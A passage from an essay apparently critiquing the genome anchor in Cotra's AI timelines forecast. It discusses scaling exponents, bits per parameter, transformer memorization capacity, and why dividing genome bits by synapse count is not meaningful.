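The exponent is also uncertain. A 2022 study of language models found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. In a comment on nostalgebraist's 2022 link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton pointed out that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore need 10 times more computation than Cotra's exponent implies. This affects the genome anchor less because, as Cotra notes, its parameter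 count is close to that of models that already existed in 2020.

With an exponent of 1, moving from 8 bits to 2 would multiply the training computation by 4 instead of 3. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, based on work at Epoch AI, notes that measured exponents vary widely between tasks. A commenter put the range at roughly 0.3 to 1.6, which would give a factor of 1.5 to 9. The author still thought an exponent of 1 was more likely than not, for theoretical reasons and because the most careful measurement for language gave that value. He was more doubtful about the length of the training episodes. Developers can do most of the training on short tasks, so multiplying the whole dataset by the length of the longest task probably overestimates the computation.

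Even a threefold change would hardly move a forecast date, because effective computation triples in less than six months at the growth rate Astral Codex Ten reports. By comparison, Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress grows to a 65-fold difference after five years.

### When no fixed rate exists

All these conversions assume that twice as many bits specify twice as many parameters, which is false when a small program generates many weights together. The generated digit network has 0.10 bits per weight, and at that rate the genome would be worth 60 billion parameters. A version with twice as many hidden neurons has 0.05 bits per weight, which would make the genome worth 120 billion. The answer therefore depends on a layer size that the experimenters chose.

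Capacity also isn't proportional to the number of parameters outside the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues found that the width a one-layer transformer needs to memorize random facts grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of these parameters grows with the square of that logarithm.

If each genomic bit counts as one yes-or-no fact, the √*N* result of Kajitsuka and Sato implies that the genome is in theory worth roughly 77,000 parameters, each with about 77,000 bits of precision, ignoring logarithmic factors. No real training method works this way, but the example shows that a parameter count means little without a stated precision.

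If the genome is a training recipe, dividing its bits by the number of synapses in the brain has no useful meaning. Six billion bits divided by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses is between 0.000006 and 0.00006 bits per synapse. A synapse could store much more than this, because most of what it stores could come from experience. Similarly, dividing the length of a language model's training code by its number of weights wouldn't show how large the model should be.
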